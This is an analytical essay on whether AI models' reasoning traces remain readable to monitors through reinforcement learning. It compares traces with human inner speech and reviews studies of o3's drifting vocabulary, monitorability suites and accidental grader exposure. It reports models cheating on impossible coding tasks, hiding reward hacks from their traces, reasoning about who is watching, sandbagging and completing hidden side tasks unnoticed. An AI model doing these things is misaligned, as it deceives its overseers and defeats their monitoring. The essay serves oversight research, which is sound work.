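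Vygotsky had better evidence that inner speech drops the subject of a sentence. He couldn't record inner speech, so he studied children who talk aloud to themselves while they play or work. As this talk became more distinct from conversation, the children dropped the subject more regularly, and he extended the trend to silent speech. He reported that his experiments showed private meanings too, but he illustrated them mainly from novels. Extending the trend to silent speech is also open to question. *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* (Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2018) cites later work on children that challenges the idea that this talk develops into adult inner speech.

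The psychologist Charles Fernyhough has since proposed that inner speech takes two forms, expanded and condensed. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes the expanded form as a dialogue that keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of conversation, and the condensed form as close to thinking in pure meanings. Condensed speech is the default in this model, and stress or a difficult task makes it expand. Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, treat the difference as a matter of degree. In their account, a speaker works out a message, puts it into words and then plans the movements of the mouth, and inner speech can stop at any of these stages.

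If Fernyhough is right, people spell out their thoughts more when a problem is hard. That would weaken the use of inner speech to predict that harder problems will make models terser. Vygotsky had reported nearly the opposite in children, whose clipped syntax was clearest when they were talking their way through a difficulty. Both could be right if difficulty makes people say more to themselves but in shorter sentences.

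### How condensed inner speech is

In a 1990 experiment by Korba, which Lœvenbruck and colleagues review, participants solved short verbal problems in their heads, reported the inner speech they had used, and then gave a full statement of their strategy. To say the full statement in the time they had taken to solve the problem, they would have had to speak at more than 4,000 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. For example, a participant who solved a problem in six seconds and needed 400 words to explain the strategy would have had to speak at 4,000 words a minute.

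The figure of 4,000 words a minute comes from comparing a thought with its explanation, so it isn't the literal speed of anyone's inner speech. Some of the explanation may describe reasoning that was never verbal, or that the participants only worked out while explaining it.

The difference is far smaller when people have to produce every word. Several studies found that people recite the same words faster silently than aloud, while others from 1962 to 1970 found similar speeds. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016), 20 adults made up sentences silently and aloud and timed themselves. Silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster, which the researchers attributed to the time it takes to move the lips and tongue. They acknowledged that self-timing needs checking against physical measurements.

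Studies of counting give a similar result. In all three experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted faster aloud also tended to count faster silently, with a correlation above 0.85 each time. Participants counted further silently than aloud in only one experiment, so silent counting probably wasn't much faster. The correlation alone couldn't show this, because it would be just as high if everyone counted twice as fast silently.

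So if the saving in Korba's experiment is real, most of it must come from leaving things out. The French writer Egger suggested in 1881 that inner speech is shorter because the tongue and lungs don't slow it down and because nobody else has to understand it. A language model has no tongue or lungs, so only the second reason could apply to its traces.

It is less clear how often people think in condensed form. On a questionnaire given to students, 36.1% of responses indicated at least some condensed inner speech, compared with 77.2% for inner dialogue. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) used a method in which participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, note what was in their minds just before it, and later describe that moment in a detailed interview, so they don't have to generalise about themselves. One participant was straightening her hair and silently telling herself, "This year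 can still be better." According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, this kind of research found inner speaking in only about 20% to 25% of samples, generally in complete sentences made of ordinary words.

This counts against Vygotsky's claim that inner speech consists entirely of predicates. But the method's repeated interviews may shape what people report, and a condensed thought may turn into a sentence as soon as someone tries to describe it. Hurlburt also has a separate category for definite thoughts without words or images. Grandchamp and colleagues cite researchers who regard these as the most condensed inner speech. On that view, the most private human thought has no words that an outsider could learn to read, and the equivalent in a model would be reasoning that never reaches the trace.

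### Shorthand with a key, and without one

Experts also abbreviate when they write, and outsiders can easily decode some of their shorthand. In chess notation, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3. The knight's starting square is omitted because it's usually clear from the position. Someone with the rules and the full list of moves can replay the game and spot a mistake if a move is illegal. English chess books used to write "P-K4" for White's opening move that they now write as "e4", but old games remain readable because both systems have published rules.

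Mathematical notation depends more on local definitions. Most mathematicians write *i* for the square root of −1, while electrical engineers write *j*, since they use *i* for current. A paper can define each symbol, but a mathematician's scrap paper may use the same symbols without definitions, and a colleague then has to work out what they mean from the calculations.

Clinical notes also use a shared code, but a less reliable one. "62M c/o SOB x2d" means that a 62-year-old man has complained of shortness of breath for two days. Any colleague can read that, but "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and a hastily written "U" for "units" can look like a zero, which turns 4 units of insulin into 40. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, bars both abbreviations from medication orders. Trained readers still make these mistakes, and a nurse who reads "40" has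 no reason to suspect an error. Semantic drift could likewise cause a monitor to misread a model's reasoning without noticing.

Stenographers write in systems such as Pitman's or Gregg's, which represent sounds with quick strokes. Outsiders can use the published system to decipher their notes, but writers also add symbols of their own, which can be much harder to work out. Charles Dickens learned a published shorthand as a young man and changed it so much that scholars have struggled to read his surviving notes.

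In Vygotsky's most extreme example, from *Anna Karenina*, the reader has no key to the abbreviations. Levin chalks the first letters of a 13-word question to Kitty, who reads it correctly and answers in initials too. Tolstoy had courted his own wife this way. Many sentences fit those 13 letters, and Kitty can pick the right one only because she already knows what Levin would want to ask.

Notation supports the pretraining view in one respect, since experts who need new symbols usually add them to a language they already share. But chess players and mathematicians publish for readers who need to follow them. A reasoning trace is better compared to scrap paper or Dickens's notes, where writers still borrow most of their code from a public one but feel free to leave out the key. DeepSeek V3.2 listed what its animal abbreviations stood for, but a model may not always do so.

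### What listeners do to a language

The usual evidence for drift is that separated communities come to speak differently. Latin became French in one place and Romanian in another, even though each generation understood its neighbours and its parents. Dialects therefore show that constant correction from an audience keeps a language usable for that audience without keeping it readable to people elsewhere.

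Small groups can also develop a private shorthand. Vygotsky borrows an example from Tolstoy, the Irten'ev brothers, whose family jargon made sense only to people who had helped create it. A model that reads its own reasoning traces resembles a very small group of this kind.

Experiments with drawings test the role of feedback more directly. In *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues had people communicate by drawing. As partners interacted, their drawings grew more alike, more refined and more symbolic, looking less like the things they stood for. How far this went depended on how closely the partners interacted.

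*Foundations of representation* (2007) used a task modelled on the game Pictionary to study how drawings change from pictures to symbols. The change required feedback and interaction between the people communicating, and repetition alone couldn't account for it. A second experiment found that the degree of interaction affected how the signs evolved.

Here, interaction with a partner made the signs abstract, which complicates the idea that listeners keep signs clear and that signs degrade when people use them alone. A drawing that no longer resembles its subject is efficient for two people who remember what it used to look like, but it gives a newcomer few clues to its meaning.

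Whether a model is more like someone drawing alone or someone drawing for a partner depends on what counts as feedback. Nobody interrupts a reasoning trace to ask what a word meant. Training does reward traces that the model itself then uses successfully, which is roughly like a partner guessing right, but a single score for a whole response is much less informative than a partner's puzzled look. If this reward is enough to turn signs into symbols, the experiments favour the erosion view. If that change requires a partner who can query and correct the signs, the experiments give the view no support.

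### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model's training partly resembles the development Vygotsky described in children, who learn speech from other people and later turn it to private use. A model learns from text, most of which people wrote for readers, and reinforcement learning then trains it to use that language for its own work. People can think in fragments without talking in fragments, so a model that must write clear answers may still produce unclear reasoning traces. But the model starts with the expanded form of language that Vygotsky attributed to writing, and its traces at first read much like its answers.

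People and models also differ in what they can leave unsaid. Vygotsky compared the missing subject of a sentence to a carried digit, which a person can hold in mind while multiplying. A model can also omit a subject that the prompt supplies, and a monitor with the same prompt can fill it in. But in a long chain of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results because the trace serves as its working memory. The words it uses to record them could still take on new meanings.

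In Gogol's novel *Dead Souls*, another of Vygotsky's examples, the title phrase at first refers to dead serfs still on the official lists. By the end it also covers the living characters, who are spiritually dead. A reader can follow the change because it happens on the page, and a patient monitor can often do the same when a model gives a word a special sense within one trace. Semantic drift over a training run would be more like the change in the Irten'ev brothers' words, which happened in conversations that outsiders never heard. Its history would be spread across millions of earlier traces that the monitor hasn't read.

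The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that language becomes terse just because it has no audience. Grandchamp and colleagues describe a view on which inner speech follows rules of efficiency, so people abbreviate and even tolerate errors as long as they can still understand themselves. This saves them time and effort, but a model gains nothing from brevity unless its training penalizes length. R1-Zero's traces grew longer without any outside reader, and Li and colleagues' model largely stopped writing in a telegraphic style once the length penalty was removed.

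Because human inner speech is often clipped, it is plausible that a model's reasoning traces would become clipped too when developers penalize length. Family jargon suggests that a model that mostly reads its own writing could also give words private meanings. Neither comparison shows how quickly meanings would change, or whether the influence of pretraining would prevent that change. To find out, researchers have to follow the same model's traces across training stages.

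## Readability across training steps and compute budgets

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing checkpoints from one run shows how reasoning traces change as reinforcement learning continues. Comparing released models is easier but less informative, because they usually also differ in pretraining, data and safety training. OpenAI has published both kinds of comparison. In its checkpoint comparisons, monitors worked about as well late in training as after the early steps, but o3 changed how it used some words.

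### Monitorability in two frontier runs

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tracked early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through reinforcement learning. Its suite has 13 evaluations spanning 24 test environments, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor.

In some evaluations, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In others, experts have listed the known ways to solve a mathematics or physics problem, and the monitor has to find one of them in the trace. The rest have an outcome that a program or a judge can check. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor has to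 detect the cheating. On g-mean2, a perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.25.

Average monitorability rose considerably in the first steps of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max run. The score mostly followed the length of the traces, since longer ones gave the monitor more information. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not materially lower monitorability at OpenAI's current scale, but they stress that they have only two runs. Scores on three artificial tests fell during o3's run. Two of these tests used science or mathematics questions with a planted hint, and their scores probably fell because o3 had begun to write less on them. The third was the sandbagging test that the team later corrected.

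The team measured monitorability, not readability. They argue that the suite covers strange wording indirectly, because the score would drop if that wording hid something the monitor needed. The mathematics and physics problems come closest to testing readability. In one, the task is to find the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two microseconds. The experts listed three routes to the answer, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity, and the monitor has to recognise one of them in the trace. On another problem, a model seemed to be using the Chinese remainder theorem, but it never named the theorem and its text was confusing, so the trace counted as unmonitorable.

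Longer traces could also hide a loss of readability. Suppose a monitor has a probability *p* of finding the evidence in any 1,000 tokens, independently of the rest of the trace. Its chance of finding it somewhere in *n* such stretches is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.3 and a trace of 3,000 tokens, the chance is about 66%. If *p* falls to 0.2 because the text becomes harder to follow, but the trace doubles to 6,000 tokens, the chance rises to about 74%, so the model would be easier to monitor overall.

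Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors and acknowledge that shared quirks of language could inflate the scores of OpenAI's other models. If the GPT-5 models learned from o3's traces, as 1a3orn suspects, GPT-5 may understand o3's odd vocabulary better than a person does. Repeating the measurements with another company's model as the monitor would help determine whether the scores are inflated.

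To check that the suite could detect a real loss of monitorability, the team trained models of o4-mini's size to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability score fell sharply, and its traces shrank drastically, with some eventually consisting of single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its reward, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop. So the suite can detect a general collapse, but it could easily miss a change of meaning that affects only a few words.

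### How o3's vocabulary changed

In work that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the text of o3's reasoning during part of its reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training. The model reasoned increasingly about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of traces in which it said that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense still increased.

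As the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in o3's reasoning traces, a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the test scenario. The results combine five alignment tests, including one in which the model can falsify a log and one in which it plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

On the log test, metagaming increased steadily while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives did affect metagaming. In a sandbagging test, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training when the researchers told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. There was no such increase when they told it that a score below the threshold would do so.

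This is the best published evidence of semantic drift in a frontier model, but a change of topic could explain part of the pattern. Suppose "watchers" always means "whoever is watching", and at first one use refers to a grader for every ten that refer to people in the story. About 9% of uses then refer to a grader. If the model later writes about graders ten times as often, that share rises to 50% without any change in the word's meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "reward" in the same way, and a grader's reward is close to the ordinary sense of that word.

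"Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, because few English speakers would use it for a grader. A better test of drift would be to measure, at each checkpoint, the share of the model's references to a grader that use the word "aggregator". If that share rose, the model's use of the word would have changed, regardless of what it was thinking about.

1a3orn wouldn't be surprised by such shifts but considers them minor, saying that bored nine-year-olds can invent more of a language in five minutes. Schoen replies that the changes in o3 go well beyond giving words slightly more formal meanings.

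Even a small shift in how a model uses a word can mislead a reader. When METR evaluated GPT-5, the model sometimes attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which METR called incorrect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not have been a mistake, because the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", and in one of them it appeared about once every 2,900 tokens. People stretch the meaning of brand names similarly. If so, a monitor that took "Redwood" literally would draw the wrong conclusion about who the model thought was testing it.

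### What safety training did to o3

Schoen argues that later safety training caused the released o3 to repeat words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" in loops. He bases this on reading one model's traces from before and after that training.

Safety training doesn't seem to have introduced all the odd words, though. One o3 trace from before that stage includes "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and another mentions a reward that "makes illusions". The later loops repeat words o3 already used, which fits Schoen's view that capability training changes how a model uses words and that something else caused the repetition.

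The effect on metagaming varied widely between tests. From late in capability training to release, the share of traces with metagaming rose on the sandbagging test (23.5% to 54.5%), barely changed on an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and fell on the log test (54.9% to 2.7%). Misaligned actions on the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight on that test or had only stopped writing about it.

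A trend from one stage of training isn't enough to predict what a released model's traces will look like. Word counts from the released o3 also can't show how much of its vocabulary came from outcome rewards.

### Forty tasks on a smaller model

Yu and colleagues followed much smaller models through outcome-based training on puzzles that a program can generate and grade. In the main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks. They measured sufficiency (whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning trace without seeing the question) and causal importance (how much the model's answer changes when they cut the trace short).

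Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less.

On a matrix puzzle, for example, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. This is a loss of coverage, since the remaining sentences were ordinary English. The model may not have needed the missing steps. On tasks where both measures ended very low, a version trained to answer immediately did as well as the reasoning version or slightly better. On the other tasks, the reasoning version scored about 18 percentage points higher. Outcome rewards can't keep a trace complete if the model can find the answer without writing out every step.

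Tasks with high sufficiency before training tended to have high sufficiency afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For causal importance, the correlation was 0.40. The training-details view predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because some tasks need written reasoning both before and after training.

An experiment on eight of the worst tasks gives better evidence, because Yu and colleagues changed the starting point themselves. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2 to 512 reasoning traces that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote as if teaching a student. The table shows approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

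| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without examples, both measures dropped quickly at the start of training and then stayed low. With even a few examples, both rose during the same outcome-based training. Accuracy was about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The team chose these tasks because plain outcome-based training had worked poorly on them, so the results without examples are worse than they would be on a typical task. But the experiment shows that identical rewards can make traces clearer or vaguer depending on how the model writes when training begins.

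### Differences between released models

In a 2025 paper on training o3 not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues compared the words in the model's traces with general web text and found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. If a word appears once in 10 million words of web text, that ratio would put it in a trace about once every 170 words. The unusual words were more common on GPQA science questions than on tests of scheming, so talk about graders can't explain them. But "overshadows" appears in o3's degenerate passages, and safety training may have contributed to the ratio.

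The share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script rose abruptly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also gives Apollo Research's figure for a version of GPT-5.2, 0.012%, slightly below GPT-5's 0.016%. The share then rose about 46-fold to 0.55% in GPT-5.3-Codex, or 55 tokens in a trace of 10,000. That looks more like a change in one model's training than a steady drift. GPT-5.3-Codex is also a specialised coding model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning.

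Monitorability is a poor measure of readability. Guan and colleagues tested several companies' models on the monitorability evaluations that need no software tools. For traces of a given length, o3 did about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, although nostalgebraist finds o3's traces far stranger than either company's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. Using OpenAI monitors may have favoured o3, but a strange trace can also reveal what a monitor is meant to detect.

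In a more controlled comparison of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI suggests that a larger model can do more of its reasoning internally for each token it writes. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell far from the trend, possibly by chance. The two curves from o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could include similar chance variation.

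By September 2026 the results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. Most of the difference came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, including more that were empty or nearly empty. Astra's actions and final answers alone were easier to monitor than Sol's.

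A smaller part of the decline involved wording. When Astra used a workaround to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but doesn't consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment. The problem differs from o3's because "modularisation" keeps its dictionary meaning, but Astra applies it to what would plainly be called cheating.

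Astra's scores don't extend the 2025 curves, because OpenAI used a different monitor for this comparison and had added new environments to the suite. OpenAI did find that Astra improved during reinforcement learning at following instructions about how to write its trace, more than earlier models had. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. For example, it could solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout. A model with that much control over its style could make its trace easier or harder to read on request. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the improvement.

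### How far the trends would have to run

What these results imply for future models depends partly on how much more reinforcement learning developers will do. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much compute each improvement takes. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores on a version of the AIME mathematics competition from about 26% to 88%. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute while it answers typically brings a similar gain. By this estimate, matching the gain from *k* times as much compute while answering takes about *k*² times as much reinforcement learning compute.

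Writing in November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold. They could afford it because they had started from almost nothing, and the increase had at most doubled the total cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by *k* multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+k}{2}$$

A further tenfold increase would make training 5.5 times as expensive, and a hundredfold increase about 50 times. Ord thought one or two more jumps of that size were possible, but that another millionfold increase was not feasible in the foreseeable future.

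If he is right, the trends would have to hold over another factor of 10 or 100 in compute, rather than a million. That is a modest extension on a logarithmic scale, since a curve that runs from 1% of the way through training to the end already covers a factor of 100. But drift may not grow logarithmically. The table shows how much drift to expect from a run with 100 times as many steps under different assumptions. Drift is measured from the 1% mark in the first row and from the start of training in the others.

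| How drift accumulates | Drift after 100 times as many steps |
|---|---|
| With the logarithm of the number of steps | 2 times as much |
| As a random walk | 10 times as much |
| At a constant rate | 100 times as much |

Two monitorability curves and one study of o3's vocabulary are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. The vocabulary study comes closest to measuring drift, but it covers only a few words in part of one run. A flat monitorability curve is compatible with all three rows if the monitor didn't need the meanings that changed.

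Developers can also spend extra compute on larger models, longer traces or more attempts at each problem instead of more training steps, and each choice could affect readability differently. Ord's relationship is based on models up to GPT-5, and better training methods may since have changed how much improvement or drift a given amount of compute produces.

Ord expected most further gains from outcome-based reinforcement learning to require longer reasoning, which in OpenAI's tests generally makes a model easier to monitor. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had ever broadly released, produced much shorter traces at medium effort than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

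## Whether readable traces were trained to be readable

Most released models write traces in close to ordinary English. That supports the pretraining view only if nothing in training pushed the traces to be readable. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described training in which the trace could influence the reward, and it is now hard to name a released model trained without any such influence.

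### How pressure reaches a trace

Some developers deliberately train models to produce readable traces, as DeepSeek did with its language-consistency reward. Some safety researchers defend a stricter reward that would penalise a model for using words in odd ways, though they accept that training a model not to mention cheating can backfire. Anwar and colleagues also trained for readability when they used recovery training on compressed traces. The same training made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from traces that nobody had damaged beforehand.

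Supervised fine-tuning on tidy traces also counts as pressure. A reader of Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's training suggested that such fine-tuning may teach a model that its trace should look nice, even if the model would otherwise have reasoned openly about misbehaving. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice.

Accidental pressure usually starts with a software error. In reinforcement learning, a program collects the model's response and passes part of it to a grader, which may be another language model. If a bug leaves the trace in that part, the trace can affect the score. Suppose two responses have the same answer, but one has a muddled trace. A grader given only the answers would score both 8 out of 10, but a grader also given the traces might score the muddled response 7. If these two responses are the whole group, GRPO converts the one-point gap into an advantage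 of +1 for the response with the clear trace and −1 for the other.

Spillover can happen without any error. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so an update that makes clear answers more likely can also make clear traces more likely. Redwood Research notes that researchers have seen training on outputs change the trace. Models also sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are supposed to evaluate, and may carry the style they learn there into the trace.

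### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic gave its fullest account of how training affects its models' reasoning traces in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company says it doesn't generally reward models for making their reasoning look a particular way. But early in training, it fine-tunes each model on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which were themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. The earliest of these models had "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. Filters with access to the traces also screened some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data.

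A technical error then gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes covered graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which estimate how much people would like a response. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely.

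Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other exposures. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Oversight also had access to Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid training on them.

Redwood Research estimates that someone reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none. At 0.01%, the same audit would find an example only about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated check that changes only the trace in a response and tests whether the reward changes.

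SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, hints at a change in what the model reveals. In this test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The grading error alone can't explain this rise, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and didn't show the ability.

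### OpenAI's policy and its lapse

OpenAI had an experimental reason to keep graders away from traces. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues made a trace-reading monitor part of the reward. This produced more capable and better-behaved agents with light training, but after heavier training the agents kept cheating and stopped revealing their intention in the trace.

When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's errors, it praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had also seen traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its own recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts, including the trace). OpenAI found the lapse after building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training.

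OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the exposure and found no difference in its monitorability score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the findings, mostly agreed. Its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

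The comparison may not rule out small effects, which could still involve many tokens in a very large training run. Two graders that never see the trace might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, and this could hide an effect of the trace on 1% of scores. If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the data would involve 1.5 billion tokens.

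The pressure could also affect only one rare kind of remark. In a hypothetical case from the review, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the model's score only in those. That is 15 trajectories per million (the review's figure of 150 is an error). The model might learn to omit such remarks without changing its monitorability score. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed something this worrying.

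OpenAI also ran experiments with varying amounts of training on traces, and several properties of the traces did not change. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. This is good evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, though others might change faster. A steady monitorability score also doesn't show that the traces kept their style, because they could have become tidier without giving a monitor any more or less to find.

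OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its trace. A model with more control may need less pressure to adopt whatever style a grader rewards, which is another reason to take small exposures seriously.

### A small run at Google

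Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that exposed the trace to the reward. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common.

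Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, there would be 1,260 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Cheating had risen by a quarter, but a monitor that counted admissions would have reported a 10% fall, and one that counted words about hacking would have reported a much larger fall.

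Google compared this with a similar run in which the trace was hidden from the reward calculation. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so exposing the trace probably caused the decline in mentions. However, the run with the exposed trace was a single small one, and its traces still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end. The figures also measure what the traces mention, not how readable they are. A model can stop mentioning a hack while still writing clearly, so this kind of pressure can leave a trace perfectly readable but less informative.

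Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to this result and notes that, oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any other current model. Nobody noticed this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet. Gemini models also generally have more control than OpenAI's. Exposure to graders might produce that pattern, but so might other differences in training, and the small run can't show whether any released Gemini model learned to write its traces under pressure from graders.

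### Two readings of Claude's traces

Schoen thinks that every Claude model's traces have in effect been trained, whether or not Anthropic intended it. He thinks spillover and leakage matter at least as much as the direct training of traces in models before Claude 4.5, and he expects habits to carry over when a new model starts from an old one's traces. He also notes that Claude's traces lack even the clipped phrases, such as "linter complaining", that he would expect from a length penalty. This is fair evidence for his view if Anthropic penalises length as heavily as other companies do, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

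Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about the cause. He guesses that Claude models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect acted on the trace. He doubts that the accidents were the main reason. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its answer, so training on answers also affects the trace. In his view, this mostly makes a model less inclined to write down reasoning it could do without, and does little to help it do hard reasoning without writing it down.

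nostalgebraist, who credits Claude's good starting point, finds it far from obvious that sending traces to a grader in some episodes, with no instructions about what to do with them, would tidy the text. Even OpenAI's direct fine-tuning of o3's traces had made them harder to read.

Whether he is right about the accidents depends on how many there were and what the grader rewarded. Suppose an untidy habit appears in half of all traces, and a grader with access to the traces penalizes it enough to push against it by 0.4 in each group of eight. The table compares the total push over 10,000 groups with a typical random movement of about 150.

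| Share of groups exposed | Total push from the grader |
|---|---|
| 8% | −320 |
| 1.5% | −60 |
| 0.01% | −0.4 |

So an 8% exposure could plausibly make a model's writing tidier over a long run, while the smaller Opus 4.6 error almost certainly couldn't, unless its place near the end of training gave it unusual influence. The 8% figure also overstates the pressure on style, because only some of the reward code used preference models. A program that checks whether a file exists doesn't reward any particular writing style. The tidier style would then have to spread from office work and graphical interface tasks to all other tasks.

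nostalgebraist's doubt is therefore reasonable as far as the accidents go, but it doesn't touch spillover. The best argument against strong spillover is o3, which wrote ordinary answers and very strange traces, so training on answers evidently doesn't always tidy the reasoning. Greenblatt's account allows for this, because OpenAI's models may keep the two kinds of writing further apart.

The two readings of Claude also overlap more than the argument suggests. Claude was fine-tuned on traces from earlier models, some of which had incentives that acted on their reasoning. That data fits both Schoen's description, inherited pressure, and nostalgebraist's, a good start. They disagree about whether readability from such a start would survive long outcome-based training with no further pressure. We can't use Claude to settle this, because no released Claude model is known to have gone through such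 training. The early incentives are also an odd explanation for readability, because they discouraged harmful content, which a model can avoid as easily in garbled prose as in clear prose.

### Which models can serve as evidence

A model is useful for testing whether traces stay readable by default only if its developer has described its training well enough to rule out the main kinds of pressure toward readability, and very few models meet that condition.

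| Model | Known pressure on its traces |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | A score for putting reasoning between tags |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fine-tuning on corrected traces, and a language-consistency reward |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A language-consistency reward and a length penalty |
| o3 before safety training | None disclosed |
| o3 as released | Fine-tuning on traces during safety training |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A grader that saw the trace in 1.5% of trajectories |
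| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Fine-tuning on earlier models' traces, and reward code that saw traces (about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview) |

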